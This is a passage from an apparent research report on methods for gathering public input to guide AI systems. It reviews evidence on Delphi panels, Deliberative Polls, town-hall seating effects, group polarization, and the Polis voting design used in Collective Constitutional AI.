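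Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea in who takes part and what feedback they get. In Dalkey's experiments, for example, the participants were students with similar knowledge, and the standard feedback consisted only of statistics, so they could see the others' positions but not their reasons. A panel that includes a locksmith, two burglary victims and a teacher has more to exchange, if the organiser passes on reasons. Rowe and Wright think that an ideal Delphi might do better than the laboratory versions, which is plausible but can't be inferred from their count. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

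In an experiment by Klaus Brockhoff with banking experts, Delphi groups that communicated by computer did better than face-to-face groups on questions of fact but worse on forecasts, with typical errors of about 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for the face-to-face groups. The experiment appears in Linstone and Turoff (1975), *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers that shares its main title with Dalkey's report. Brockhoff cautions that the groups weren't strictly comparable because several people had dropped out. In the largest face-to-face group, two of the ten members never expressed an opinion, whereas a Delphi organiser would have had an answer from each of them.

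### Experts and lay people

RAND designed Delphi for experts, but public panels on AI recruit ordinary people. OBrien collects results from several studies that gave both kinds of panel the same task. In one, 26 experts and 25 housewives gave remarkably similar answers about the future of communications services in the home. Another study asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. Gordon Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students, and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences from the experts. He concluded that expertise may not be relevant to questions about values.

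These comparisons support using lay panels only up to a point. Two panels can agree on a forecast and both be wrong, and forecasting what Americans will value differs from judging what they ought to value. In a study of health planning that used the nominal group technique, experts produced higher-quality plans than consumers did. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. A developer that asks the public for advice and then has its own staff grade the answers might lose the ideas its staff couldn't have supplied.

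### What makes people revise

The most relevant figures for a values panel come from an experiment by Mulgrave and Ducanis, reported in Linstone and Turoff's collection. They ran a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. Some questions were about facts, and others asked what people in the United States would value in 1980 and what they ought to value. Between rounds, the students saw the median, the interquartile range and their own previous answer, but no reasons for the answers.

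The researchers compared the most and least dogmatic students, as measured by a personality test. The table gives the percentage of each group who, in the second round, changed their answers about what values ought to be.

| Previous answer | Most dogmatic students | Least dogmatic students |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the middle half | 13% | 7% |
| Outside the middle half | 72% | 59% |

So on questions with no correct answer, most of the people with unusual views changed them after seeing only statistics. Some would probably have changed anyway, since an unusual answer can be a careless one, and no comparison group answered twice without feedback. The figures also don't show how far people moved, or in which direction. But the gap is so wide that the reported median very likely contributed to it.

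Mulgrave and Ducanis expected dogmatic people to change their answers less than others, but found that they changed them more. They suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the median was the only one available. An organiser who assumes that the most rigid panelists will defend a minority view could therefore be badly mistaken.

The effect of confidence on revision is less clear. In another chapter, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe asking a class of transport planners to rate the goals of a road project. They found only sketchy evidence that a person's confidence was connected to how far that person moved towards the centre. The people who felt most in agreement with the rest of the class changed more in the second round. Those who conformed most strongly were unhappy with the Delphi afterwards, though the researchers couldn't tell which caused which. On a values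 panel, people who regret having moved may not stand by what the panel said in their name.

Delphi participants respond to facts about the question as well as to each other's answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried two additions to the usual feedback of median and quartiles. Adding individual percentiles didn't improve accuracy, but adding a relevant fact did, by a statistically significant amount, and also led participants to change more answers. So a new fact about the question seems to help more than further detail about what the others think. On the lock panel, "burglars rarely pick locks" would be such a fact. But the experimenters knew the right answers and could tell which facts were relevant, whereas the organiser of a values panel has to decide whether the burglary figures are more relevant than someone's account of coming home to a burgled house.

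The form of feedback may matter little if panelists start out close to agreement. *A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson, 2017) found no evidence of a difference between the three strategies in a setting with high initial agreement. We can infer little from this about a panel that starts out evenly split.

### Agreement without accuracy

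This revision might produce agreement without making anyone more accurate. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) address this by distinguishing opinion change in general from "virtuous opinion change", meaning change for the better. They also warn that an apparent consensus may make a group more confident in an error that most of its members share.

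In one experiment, participants made forecasts, saw a group's forecasts and could then revise their own. The researchers controlled what participants saw, so they could vary the group's size and diversity of opinion without assembling a real group. Participants were more likely to revise their forecasts when the group was small or large than when it was medium-sized, but group size did not affect how much the forecasts improved. An organiser could therefore choose a group size that leads more people to revise without gaining any accuracy.

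Rowe and Wright's count and Dalkey's results both support the claim that Delphi medians have usually become more accurate. This is the best evidence that Delphi does more than make answers converge. Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from both the group's median and the truth. People apparently had some sense of when they were guessing, as Becker and colleagues also found in their decentralized networks.

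Only half of this reply applies to questions about values, because a panelist's answer can be compared with the median but not with a true answer. Good reasons could replace Dalkey's second factor, distance from the true answer, but the case for revision would then depend on the reasons the organiser circulates, and the median alone doesn't give a panelist any.

Sending back averages also makes later answers less informative. In Dalkey's first rounds, the average error was roughly proportional to the spread of the answers, so independent agreement was a modest sign of accuracy (the correlation for individual questions was only 0.26). Once people have seen the median, a narrow spread may mean only that they have moved towards it. On value questions, too, the first round is the best record of how many people held each view before the process began to affect them, and readers lose that record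 if the organiser publishes only the final round.

### When the organiser lies

Several researchers have tested directly whether a hub can capture a panel, by sending participants false summaries.

Scheibe and colleagues ran a Delphi study on a question of priorities. The 21 participants considered a hypothetical two-mile transport link between a city centre and its new suburbs, which might run through a park, a historic district or a poor neighbourhood. They proposed 77 objectives, which the researchers grouped into nine goals. Participants then rated the importance of each goal on a nine-point scale, with 9 the most important, and saw the distribution of ratings after each round.

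After the first round, the researchers altered the distribution of ratings for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs low, so that the group seemed to care about it much less than it did. They chose this goal because participants had largely agreed on it, and they expected the false figures to greatly surprise most of them. Several participants moved towards the false average, rather than ignoring it or raising their ratings to pull it back up. At least eight of the 21 (38 percent) changed their rating. By the same calculation, the figure was below 30 percent for each of the other eight goals.

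The researchers then reported the second-round ratings truthfully. Participants saw that the group was closer to their original view than they had thought, and by the third round the ratings were again close to those of the first. The average was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth. Scheibe and colleagues treat the remaining drop as a lasting effect of the deception, but it is small enough to be ordinary drift. The average for making the road attractive, which nobody had tampered with, rose by 0.62 over the same rounds.

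The recovery is encouraging because a simple averaging model predicts lasting damage. The five raters in the earlier example stay at 55 after the false report because they know only their latest number, whereas real people remember what they thought at the start. One false summary may therefore do little permanent harm if the next one is accurate.

However, a dishonest organiser has no reason to stop after one round. In a larger test, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers answered the same thirty factual questions. One group received false statistics on fifteen of the questions, and the other group on the remaining fifteen. Another group of officers did a similar exercise with statements about values. In both exercises, the false statistics were highly effective at steering officers to a chosen answer, and extra rounds increased the effect.

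Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from false group feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They knew more than enough to give reasonable answers, but most still moved towards a false group response, and repetition strengthened the effect. They also mostly became more confident over the rounds, whereas the officers' confidence had fallen.

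These results fit the definition of capture closely. The false figures represented nobody's views and came with no reasons, so their influence came entirely from the organiser's position. The results also show a weakness of anonymity. A panelist who hears around a table that "most of us don't care about cost" can ask the others whether that's true, but in a Delphi she can ask only the person who sent the figures.

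Honest organisers can easily protect a panel against false statistics by letting everyone download the anonymous answers and calculate the median themselves. Written reasons are harder to check. If the organiser reduces the burglary victims' objection to "some safety concerns", the summary contains no false statement, and another honest editor might have written the same thing. The same problem arises if an AI system writes the summary.

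### The Policy Delphi

In 1969, Murray Turoff, then a systems analyst in the US government, introduced the Policy Delphi, a version of Delphi for policy disputes. In his view, policy questions have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". A Policy Delphi aims to find the strongest opposing positions and the arguments for each, and somebody else then makes the decision. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

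Turoff's chapter in Linstone and Turoff's collection divides a Delphi study into six phases. The organisers define the issue and then collect the options. Participants give their initial positions, and the organisers look for the reasons behind any disagreement. Participants then assess those reasons and reconsider the options. This would take five rounds of questionnaires, but most organisers keep to three or four by supplying the obvious options themselves and asking for positions and assumptions at the start. As a result, ideas that participants add later get less scrutiny than those the organisers began with.

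Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and for how much they trust it. On the lock question, the scales could distinguish someone who thinks it would be wrong for the chatbot to ask about motives from someone who would like it to ask but expects burglars to lie. An ordinary vote would put them on the same side. The scales have no neutral answer because Turoff wants people to think until they can take a side, though they may always answer "no judgment".

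The organisers can also measure how far subgroups disagree. Turoff describes an index by Jerry Schneider, who used the method for transport planning in Seattle. It adds up the gaps between the subgroups' average ratings:

$$P = \sum_{g<h} \left|\bar{v}_g - \bar{v}_h\right|$$

Here $\bar{v}_g$ is the average rating in subgroup $g$. Suppose panelists rate desirability from 1 (very desirable) to 4 (very undesirable). For "always refuse", people who have been burgled average 1, people who have locked themselves out average 4, and everybody else averages 2.5. The gaps between pairs of subgroups are 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to a $P$ of 6. For "ask why", the averages are 2, 2.5 and 2, so $P$ is 1. The index depends on how the organiser draws the subgroups. If each subgroup were split evenly between supporters and opponents, the averages would match and $P$ would be 0, even if the panel disagreed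 strongly.

Turoff thinks the number of rounds matters because people with strong views often can't imagine that an intelligent person disagrees with them. When they see the first set of votes, they assume the others haven't understood and write a few simple comments to correct them. They begin to argue carefully only in the third round, when they see the other side's arguments. If he is right, a panel that stops after two rounds will record opposing positions at their weakest. A Policy Delphi can also begin in agreement and end in disagreement, which Turoff regards as a kind of learning.

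A national Delphi on drug-abuse policy, which Irene Anne Jillson reports in the same collection, shows that average ratings can hide disagreement. The panel's average rating was "may or may not be feasible" for 21 objectives, but that was the most common answer for only eight of them. For eleven, the panelists had split into camps or scattered across the scale. Seven objectives averaged "neither desirable nor undesirable" on the separate desirability scale, and the votes on all seven had also split or scattered. Anyone who read only the averages would have mistaken the panel's strong, conflicting views for indifference. Jillson returned the disputed objectives to the panel for another vote.

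Jillson saw these splits by looking at the whole distribution, which any Delphi organiser could do. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that the organiser stop when the distribution settles, even into two camps, rather than continue until people agree. They set the threshold at a 15 percent change between rounds, because about that share of the people already at the most popular rating still changed their rating. Eight of their nine goals had met this standard by the third round.

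There is much less evidence that a Policy Delphi works better than the alternatives. In one of Turoff's examples, about eighty residents of San Mateo County, California, rated options for their local government, but Turoff says the study had no way to explore why people disagreed. In another, a 1970 study of civil defence, participants argued both sides of about seventy items and wrote about eight times as much as they were given to read. These are case reports with no second panel for comparison. They show that the format can reveal disagreement, but four tables with good note-takers might have done the same.

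*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 1974 study by Van de Ven and Delbecq as evidence that Delphi led to better decisions than uncontrolled discussion on a controversial and emotionally charged problem. Such a problem is closer to the work of a panel guiding AI than questions about telephones in Africa are, though the strength of the result depends on how well the study measured decision quality.

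Dissenters can also drop out of a Delphi. Turoff warns that they often do when organisers fail to explore a strong minority view, and that this leaves an artificial consensus. If six of the twenty lock panelists want the chatbot to refuse and four of them stop returning the forms, support for refusing falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent without anyone changing their mind. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

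## Measurements of discussion in Deliberative Polls and town halls

A Delphi panel avoids the problems of conversation because its members don't talk to each other, but most public panels bring people together for discussion. Critics of such discussions worry mainly that people may converge on one view because they dislike disagreeing, talk one another into more extreme positions, or drift towards the views of those who are used to being heard, such as men, graduates and the well-off.

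Researchers have looked for all three effects in real discussions of crime, pensions, immigration and taxes. These topics mostly raise questions without a correct answer, so the findings should apply better to panels that guide AI than findings from studies of guesses about sweets or telephones.

### Group polarization

The best-known warning about group discussion comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) describes group polarization, the tendency of people in a group to move further in the direction they already leaned. For example, neighbours who mildly favour gun control will probably favour it strongly after meeting to discuss it.

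Averaging alone can't explain such shifts, because it keeps everyone within the group's initial range. In a study of punitive damages described in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein, 2002), 27 percent of juries awarded at least as much as the highest amount any juror had favoured beforehand.

Sunstein offers three explanations. One is that a group with a shared leaning hears a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose five panelists all lean towards having the chatbot refuse to explain lock-picking, and each arrives with three reasons for refusing and one for explaining, all different. Once they have shared them all, each knows fifteen reasons for refusing and five for explaining. The ratio hasn't changed, but the lead has grown from two reasons to ten. Another explanation is that people want to be seen in a certain way. Someone who thinks of herself as unusually cautious may raise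 her rating when she finds that the rest of the table is just as cautious. Finally, people grow more confident when others agree with them, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from mostly liberal Boulder and people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so participants from the two cities ended further apart. Views within the groups also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later account by the same researchers, stresses that even people's anonymous opinions shifted in these ways.

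The experiment had no groups that mixed the two cities, so it can't show whether mixing would have prevented the shift. A panel that recruits a cross-section of the public is unlikely to be as one-sided as a group of Boulder liberals, but individual tables might be. If ten of twenty panelists favour explaining and ten favour refusing, and the organiser seats them randomly at tables of five, each table has about a 30 percent chance of having at least four people on the same side.

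Sunstein sees a use for meetings of like-minded people. Low-status members may say little in mixed groups, which tend to give their views the least weight, so meeting separately is sometimes the only way for those views to develop. He recommends that such groups also hear opposing arguments at some point.

### Three measures in 21 Deliberative Polls

The largest set of measurements comes from Deliberative Polls, a format that some forums on AI have adopted. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, assign people randomly to small groups, and give everyone a balanced briefing. The groups hold lightly moderated discussions and, between sessions, question a panel of experts in a plenary. In network terms, a Deliberative Poll is a set of separate clusters that all hear the same experts. Participants fill in private questionnaires before and after, and nobody asks them to reach agreement.

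Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, pooled 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest elsewhere, including China and Bulgaria. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the researchers put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three numbers.

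- **Homogenization** is the fall in the spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation.
- **Polarization** is the movement of the group's mean towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
- **Domination** is the movement of the group's mean towards the starting mean of its socially advantaged members, which here means men, the better educated or people with higher incomes.

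Each number is negative if the group moved the other way. Suppose five people rate how cautious a chatbot should be at 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and after discussion the first drops to 0.7 and the second rises to 0.3. The standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.15, so homogenization is 0.09. The mean falls from 0.46 to 0.44, which is towards the nearer end of the scale, so polarization is 0.02. If the men are the three who started at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the group mean moved towards their starting mean of 0.3, so domination by men is also 0.02. If the men are instead the two who started at 0.9 and 0.2, the group mean moved away from their starting mean of 0.55, so domination by men is −0.02.

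| Measure | Average over all pairs | Share of pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These averages are tiny. The average group homogenized about as much as a group of twenty would if only two people, at opposite ends of the scale, each moved 0.1 towards the middle. The average for polarization is negative, so groups on the whole became slightly more moderate. Several of the figures differ significantly from zero, but with 2,601 pairs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

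The average person's opinion moved by 0.203 and the average group's mean by 0.092, so participants weren't just repeating their first answers. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants mostly weighed the merits of the arguments in the discussions, because social pressure would have pushed the three measures in the feared directions much more often.

### What the averages can hide

That conclusion goes further than the data support. A group's polarization score is the change in its mean, signed to show whether the group moved towards or away from the extreme, so the scores typically had a size of about 0.09. They average −0.022 because movements in the two directions largely cancelled out. The result is good evidence that discussion has no general tendency to push people to extremes, but much weaker evidence about what will happen to one panel, which could move nine points on a 100-point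 scale in either direction.

The measure of domination also misses most of what this report calls capture. If the five raters sit in a star with the person at 0.9 at the hub, they all settle at 0.625 in the averaging model. If the person at the hub is a woman and the three people at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are men, the group has moved away from the men's view, so domination by men is about −0.17. Polarization is also about −0.17, because the mean has moved away from the nearer end of the scale. Two of the three measures are therefore negative, which indicates the opposite of a problem, even though one person has taken over the group.

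This case would show up in the homogenization measure, with a score of 0.24. The average score was only 0.013, so complete takeovers like this can't have been common unless many other groups grew much more divided. Milder capture would be harder to detect, because a talkative member who wins over two or three waverers barely changes the spread. If such members are as likely to pull in one direction as the other, their effects on the mean also cancel out across hundreds of groups.

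The researchers also measured how far each side moved towards the other's starting position. Women moved 0.027 and men moved 0.033. On education and income, too, the advantaged side moved further. But people with all three advantages moved 0.031, while everyone else moved 0.066 towards them. Only this last result resembles the original worry, and it is hard to reconcile with the score of −0.015 in the table. "Everyone else" made up over 80 percent of participants, so their movement should have shifted the group's mean in the same direction.

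None of the three measures can detect capture by the organiser. Everyone in a poll reads the same briefing and listens to the same experts, so a slanted briefing could shift every group in the same direction without making any group more uniform or more deferential to men. The study also includes no open plenaries, stars or rings for comparison, so it can't show that the Deliberative Poll's topology does better than another. James Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, devised the Deliberative Poll. The researchers have made their data public, so others can check the calculations, but the choice of what to measure matters at least as much.

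A panel that becomes more extreme hasn't necessarily gone wrong, either. Luskin and colleagues point out that inattention and ignorance keep people's answers near the middle of the scale. When people learn about an issue, they may move outwards because they have formed a view. This probably applies to many questions about AI. Someone who has never thought about chatbots and locks might start at 0.5 and sensibly end at 0.8.

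### Tables with random seating

A set of town halls in the United States allowed researchers to separate the effect of a particular table from that of the shared briefing. On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in nineteen cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. The organisers randomly assigned them to tables of about ten, each with a trained moderator. Researchers surveyed people as they arrived and again at the end of the day, and analysed answers from 2,793 people at 339 tables.

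When people are seated at random, any initial differences between liberals at conservative tables and liberals at liberal tables are due to chance. If the two groups' average views differ by the evening, the likely cause is the people they sat with.

The more conservative a person's tablemates were at the start, the further that person moved in a conservative direction. This was true of liberals, moderates and conservatives. People at the same table also changed their minds together on particular proposals, such as cutting defence spending or taxing the rich, by more than their general shift to the left or right could explain. The researchers found the same patterns in a 2007 event on health care in California.

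They looked for polarization as an extra push on conservatives at very conservative tables and on liberals at very liberal ones, and found no sign of it. This test is stricter than Sunstein's definition, which requires only that a group move further in the direction it already leaned. The result rules out such an extra push, but people at a conservative table could still have ended the day more conservative than they would have at a different table.

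An organiser can't tell from the shared changes at each table whether good arguments or one forceful speaker produced them. The researchers favour good arguments, partly because people who found the discussion informative tended to move against their own leaning, with liberals becoming more open to spending cuts and conservatives to taxes on the rich. People also gave their final answers privately, which reduces the pressure to conform. But participants may well call a discussion informative because it changed their minds, and a private survey can't show whether the person who changed them had better reasons or just spoke more.

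The effects of who happens to sit together mostly average out over 339 tables, but not in a panel with four. If the locksmith sits at one table and both burglary victims at another, the two tables may form quite different views.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the make-up of discussion groups had little effect, unlike studies that found tablemates matter. The randomized experiment took place within a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Only 132 people took part, so it could easily have missed an effect that a study of 2,793 people would detect.

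### Which features prevent polarization

Deliberative Polls and the Colorado groups differ in several ways at once, so it isn't obvious why discussion polarized people in the Colorado groups but doesn't in the Polls. Sunstein credits the Polls' briefings, which show participants competing claims about facts and values. Other possible explanations are the mixing of opinions, the moderators, the private final answers and the absence of any need to agree.

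Researchers have isolated the mixing of opinions better than any other feature of these discussions. In 2012, a team in Turku, Finland, surveyed residents about immigration, excluded those with moderate views and invited others to a day of discussion. The team randomly assigned the 207 attendees to either like-minded groups or mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters of immigration. All received the same briefing, and every group had a moderator and written rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions. Another 369 people only filled in surveys.

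On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are friendlier to immigration, opponents' scores rose from 4.33 to 6.12 in mixed groups. Opponents' scores also rose in like-minded groups, by 0.67, although these opponents should have become more hostile if Sunstein's account applied. Supporters became slightly more supportive in like-minded groups and changed little in mixed groups.

Among people who only answered surveys, opponents rose by 0.49 and supporters fell by 0.51, perhaps because extreme first answers often include some error that disappears the second time. Compared with these changes, discussion among like-minded opponents had almost no effect, and discussion among like-minded supporters polarized them more than their small rise suggests. Mixing clearly affected the opponents, although those in mixed groups started with stronger views and so had more room to move. The sample may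 have been milder than the population, because the 97 invited opponents who stayed away held more hostile views on average than the 86 who came.

*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) uses a Finnish experiment on immigration to compare people who became more extreme with people who became more moderate. It found no difference between the groups in social background, thinking or feelings, and it disputes treating the first group as a failure of deliberation. An organiser therefore can't assume that people who become more extreme are less thoughtful.

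Moderators and discussion rules have been tested directly, but only together. In *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland in like-minded groups. Half the groups talked freely. The others had rules about listening, justifying claims and staying open to other views, along with a neutral moderator who made sure everyone could speak. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the free discussions but not in the structured ones. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same contrast for attitudes to a linguistic minority, in discussions both online and in person. The two papers probably draw on the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

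This is the most useful finding for an organiser who can't guarantee balanced tables. It doesn't show whether the moderator is necessary or a printed card with the rules would be enough. A moderator also becomes part of the communication network, because everyone at the table hears them and they can decide which quiet person to call on next. None of these experiments measured whether moderators steered their groups.

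None of these studies tested briefings alone. In Turku, the share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent. The gains were similar in like-minded and mixed groups and came on questions that the briefing had covered, so factual accuracy depended on the briefing rather than on who sat together. People who learned more did not change their opinions more, except that the supporters in like-minded groups who became more extreme were those who had learned nothing. Because everyone received the briefing, it is unknown what the groups would have done without it.

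Private final answers can't be enough to keep opinions from becoming more extreme, since this happened in Colorado even when people answered anonymously. Deliberative Polls also discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion, which should make it harder for people to follow an emerging majority. This seems sensible given the colour games, where people who saw only one another's choices gave way to a minority, but no experiment here has varied this rule on its own.

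*Deliberation and Polarization* tested the effect of having to agree in a laboratory experiment with 216 people. Groups divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The researchers varied whether the groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether they had to agree unanimously or took the median of their members' choices. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards a fair division, so even like-minded groups don't always go to extremes. The task may have contributed to this result, because people who argue for fairness probably have an advantage when a group divides money, much as those who argued for higher damages did in the jury study. A question about lock-picking gives neither side such an obvious advantage.

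### Who does the talking

Opinions before and after a discussion don't show who spoke. According to Luskin and colleagues, Alice Siu found in a 2009 dissertation that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about equal lengths of time and used similar numbers of words. This suggests that neither group dominated, but a few individuals still could have. Suppose five men and five women talk for an hour. If one man and one woman speak for twenty minutes each, and the other eight people speak for two and a half minutes each, the men as a group and the women as a group still speak for half an hour each.

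A group's decision rule can affect how much women speak compared with men. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker had groups of five decide how to redistribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. When women were a minority in a group that decided by majority, they spoke less than men and had less authority. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously and when groups with many women decided by majority.

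A likely reason is that a unanimity rule gives every member a veto, so the others have to find out what a quiet member thinks. Under majority rule, a minority can be ignored, and women gain a stronger voice only when there are more of them. Seating therefore matters even when the number of links between members stays the same. If a panel of twenty has eight women, the organiser can seat two at each of four tables, where they will be outnumbered, or four at each of two tables, where they will be the majority. Under majority rule, spreading them evenly may give all eight a weaker voice, even though it looks fairer.

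*Talking with like-minded people*, which also studies 207 participants in discussions about immigration, suggests that people who are less equipped to face disagreement may similarly find it easier to take part in like-minded groups. In Turku, though, mixed groups made an average of 70.8 contributions, compared with 50.7 in like-minded groups. These averages don't show how evenly members contributed.

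Requiring unanimity may bring out quiet members, but it also puts pressure on anyone who holds out, and Luskin and colleagues expect more homogenization whenever a group has to agree. Deliberative Polls avoid that pressure by not asking for a joint decision, so no member can use a veto to make the others listen. If the two burglary victims sit at different tables and say nothing, their private questionnaires will still record that they want the chatbot to refuse, but the other people at their tables won't have heard why.

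## Collective Constitutional AI and other pilots where people vote on statements

In some AI pilots, participants write short statements and vote on one another's instead of talking, which avoids the question of who talks most. Software selects which statements each participant sees.

The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation. They recruited 1,002 US adults, told them that their input would become rules for training a chatbot, and asked them to help write those rules (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it included only people who had recently read or talked about generative AI. In earlier trials without this filter, participants had submitted confused and off-topic statements.

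The pilot used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website that shows participants one statement at a time and lets them vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before they could write one. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 votes each, although dividing the total by the 1,002 participants gives 38. The total may include votes from people whom the organisers later removed.

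### Links that run through statements

Suppose the locksmith takes part and writes "Burglars rarely pick locks". Anyone who receives it can vote on it, but they can't ask her how she knows or find out that she is a locksmith. If they think she's wrong, they can write a statement of their own, which she may never see.

The links also run mostly from earlier participants to later ones. Someone who takes part on the first day can't vote on a statement from the second day without coming back. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that only about 8.5 percent of participants returned for a second session. The earliest participants in the pilot therefore saw mainly the organisers' seed statements, while later ones also saw statements from earlier participants.

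The number of statements each person voted on was about 13 percent of the 275 that passed moderation. If the software had chosen statements at random from those 275, two participants would on average have voted on only four or five of the same ones.

This arrangement removes several problems seen in experiments on discussion. Nobody can dominate by talking, and the voting card doesn't show how other people voted, so there is no visible majority to follow. Organisers can show participants a live map of opinion groups, which might bring back some pressure to follow the majority. When Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues described the method in *Polis* (2021), nobody had studied how the map affects behaviour.

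Influence now lies with the organisers who write the seed statements, the moderators who admit or reject statements, and the software that picks the next one. Together they decide what appears on the card, forming a hub through which participants must go to hear each other. In People Powered's *Transparency and explainability*, Polis founder Colin Megill acknowledges the software's role, saying "we own the attention mechanism", and adds that the project has no profit motive. The code is public, so outsiders can at least examine how this part of the hub works.

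### How Polis picks the next statement

Polis draws the next statement by lot, with unequal odds. Small and colleagues give each statement the weight

$$\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\left(1+2^{\,3-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

and a statement's chance of coming up is its weight divided by the total weight of all the statements that the participant could still receive. $S$ is the number of votes the statement has so far. The shares of agreement, $a$, and of passes, $p$, both start at one half and move as votes arrive:

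$$a = \frac{\text{agreements}+1}{S+2}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{passes}+1}{S+2}$$

$E$ is higher for statements that do more to separate participants on the opinion map. The last factor gives new statements a boost, which starts at 9 and falls towards 1. With $E$ at zero, the weights work out as follows:

| Votes so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 10 agree | 6.4 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.9 |
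| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

Gelauff points out how lopsided this is. If $E$ is the same for both, a statement with ten agreements is 121 times as likely to appear as one with ten disagreements. With thirty votes each, the ratio is 961. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says on its page *Semi Randomly* that divisive statements are more likely to appear, but this is true only if they separate participants strongly enough. The evenly split statement in the table would need a $1+E$ about 1.8 times as large to be as likely to appear as the unanimously popular one.

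The penalty for passes matters most for accuracy. Few people know how burglars get in, so the honest response to the locksmith's statement is to pass. If the first three voters pass, the statement's weight drops from 5.1 to 0.06, and it may take a long time to recover because hardly anyone sees it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but also mentions a debate about whether technical language leads people to pass on expert opinion.

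A low weight leaves a statement's agreement rate dependent on a few early votes, though it doesn't directly lower the rate. It also keeps other participants from learning from the statement.

This formula was in use during the pilot, unless the organisers' modifications changed it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the two periods to measure how much the weighting affects results. The size of the bias in the odds is clear, but its effect on a panel's conclusions will remain unclear until somebody makes this comparison.

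### Seeds and moderators

Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the outcome, because only the first few voters were likely to see them instead of participants' own statements. The final text, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), gives some reason to doubt this. It includes, in nearly the same words, two ideas from the seeds: that the AI should be "as helpful to the user as possible" and that it should not "say racist or sexist things". The twentieth principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical to one in Anthropic's own constitution, so it may well have come from a seed.

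The seed statements were useful, because people in trials without them were often confused about what to write. But about half of the concepts in the public constitution overlap with those in Anthropic's, and the design can't show how much of this overlap came from the seeds and how much participants would have produced unprompted.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the pilot, reports that CIP moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. CIP removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and reworded some statements so that it could keep them. About three quarters of the submissions were removed. One of these was "The AI should report illegal activity", which CIP rejected because a chatbot couldn't do it. The decision is defensible, but whoever wrote the statement was presumably worried about helping criminals,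 as the two burglary victims are. Polis doesn't tell participants whether moderators accepted their statements, so that person had no reason to try again with different wording.

Gelauff studied other conversations and compared rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with similar statements in the same conversations. The rejected statements drew about 9 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed. This is fairly reassuring about moderators' motives, because they seem to remove statements that people find unclear or irrelevant more than statements that people oppose. The comparison can't cover statements that moderators rejected before participants saw them.

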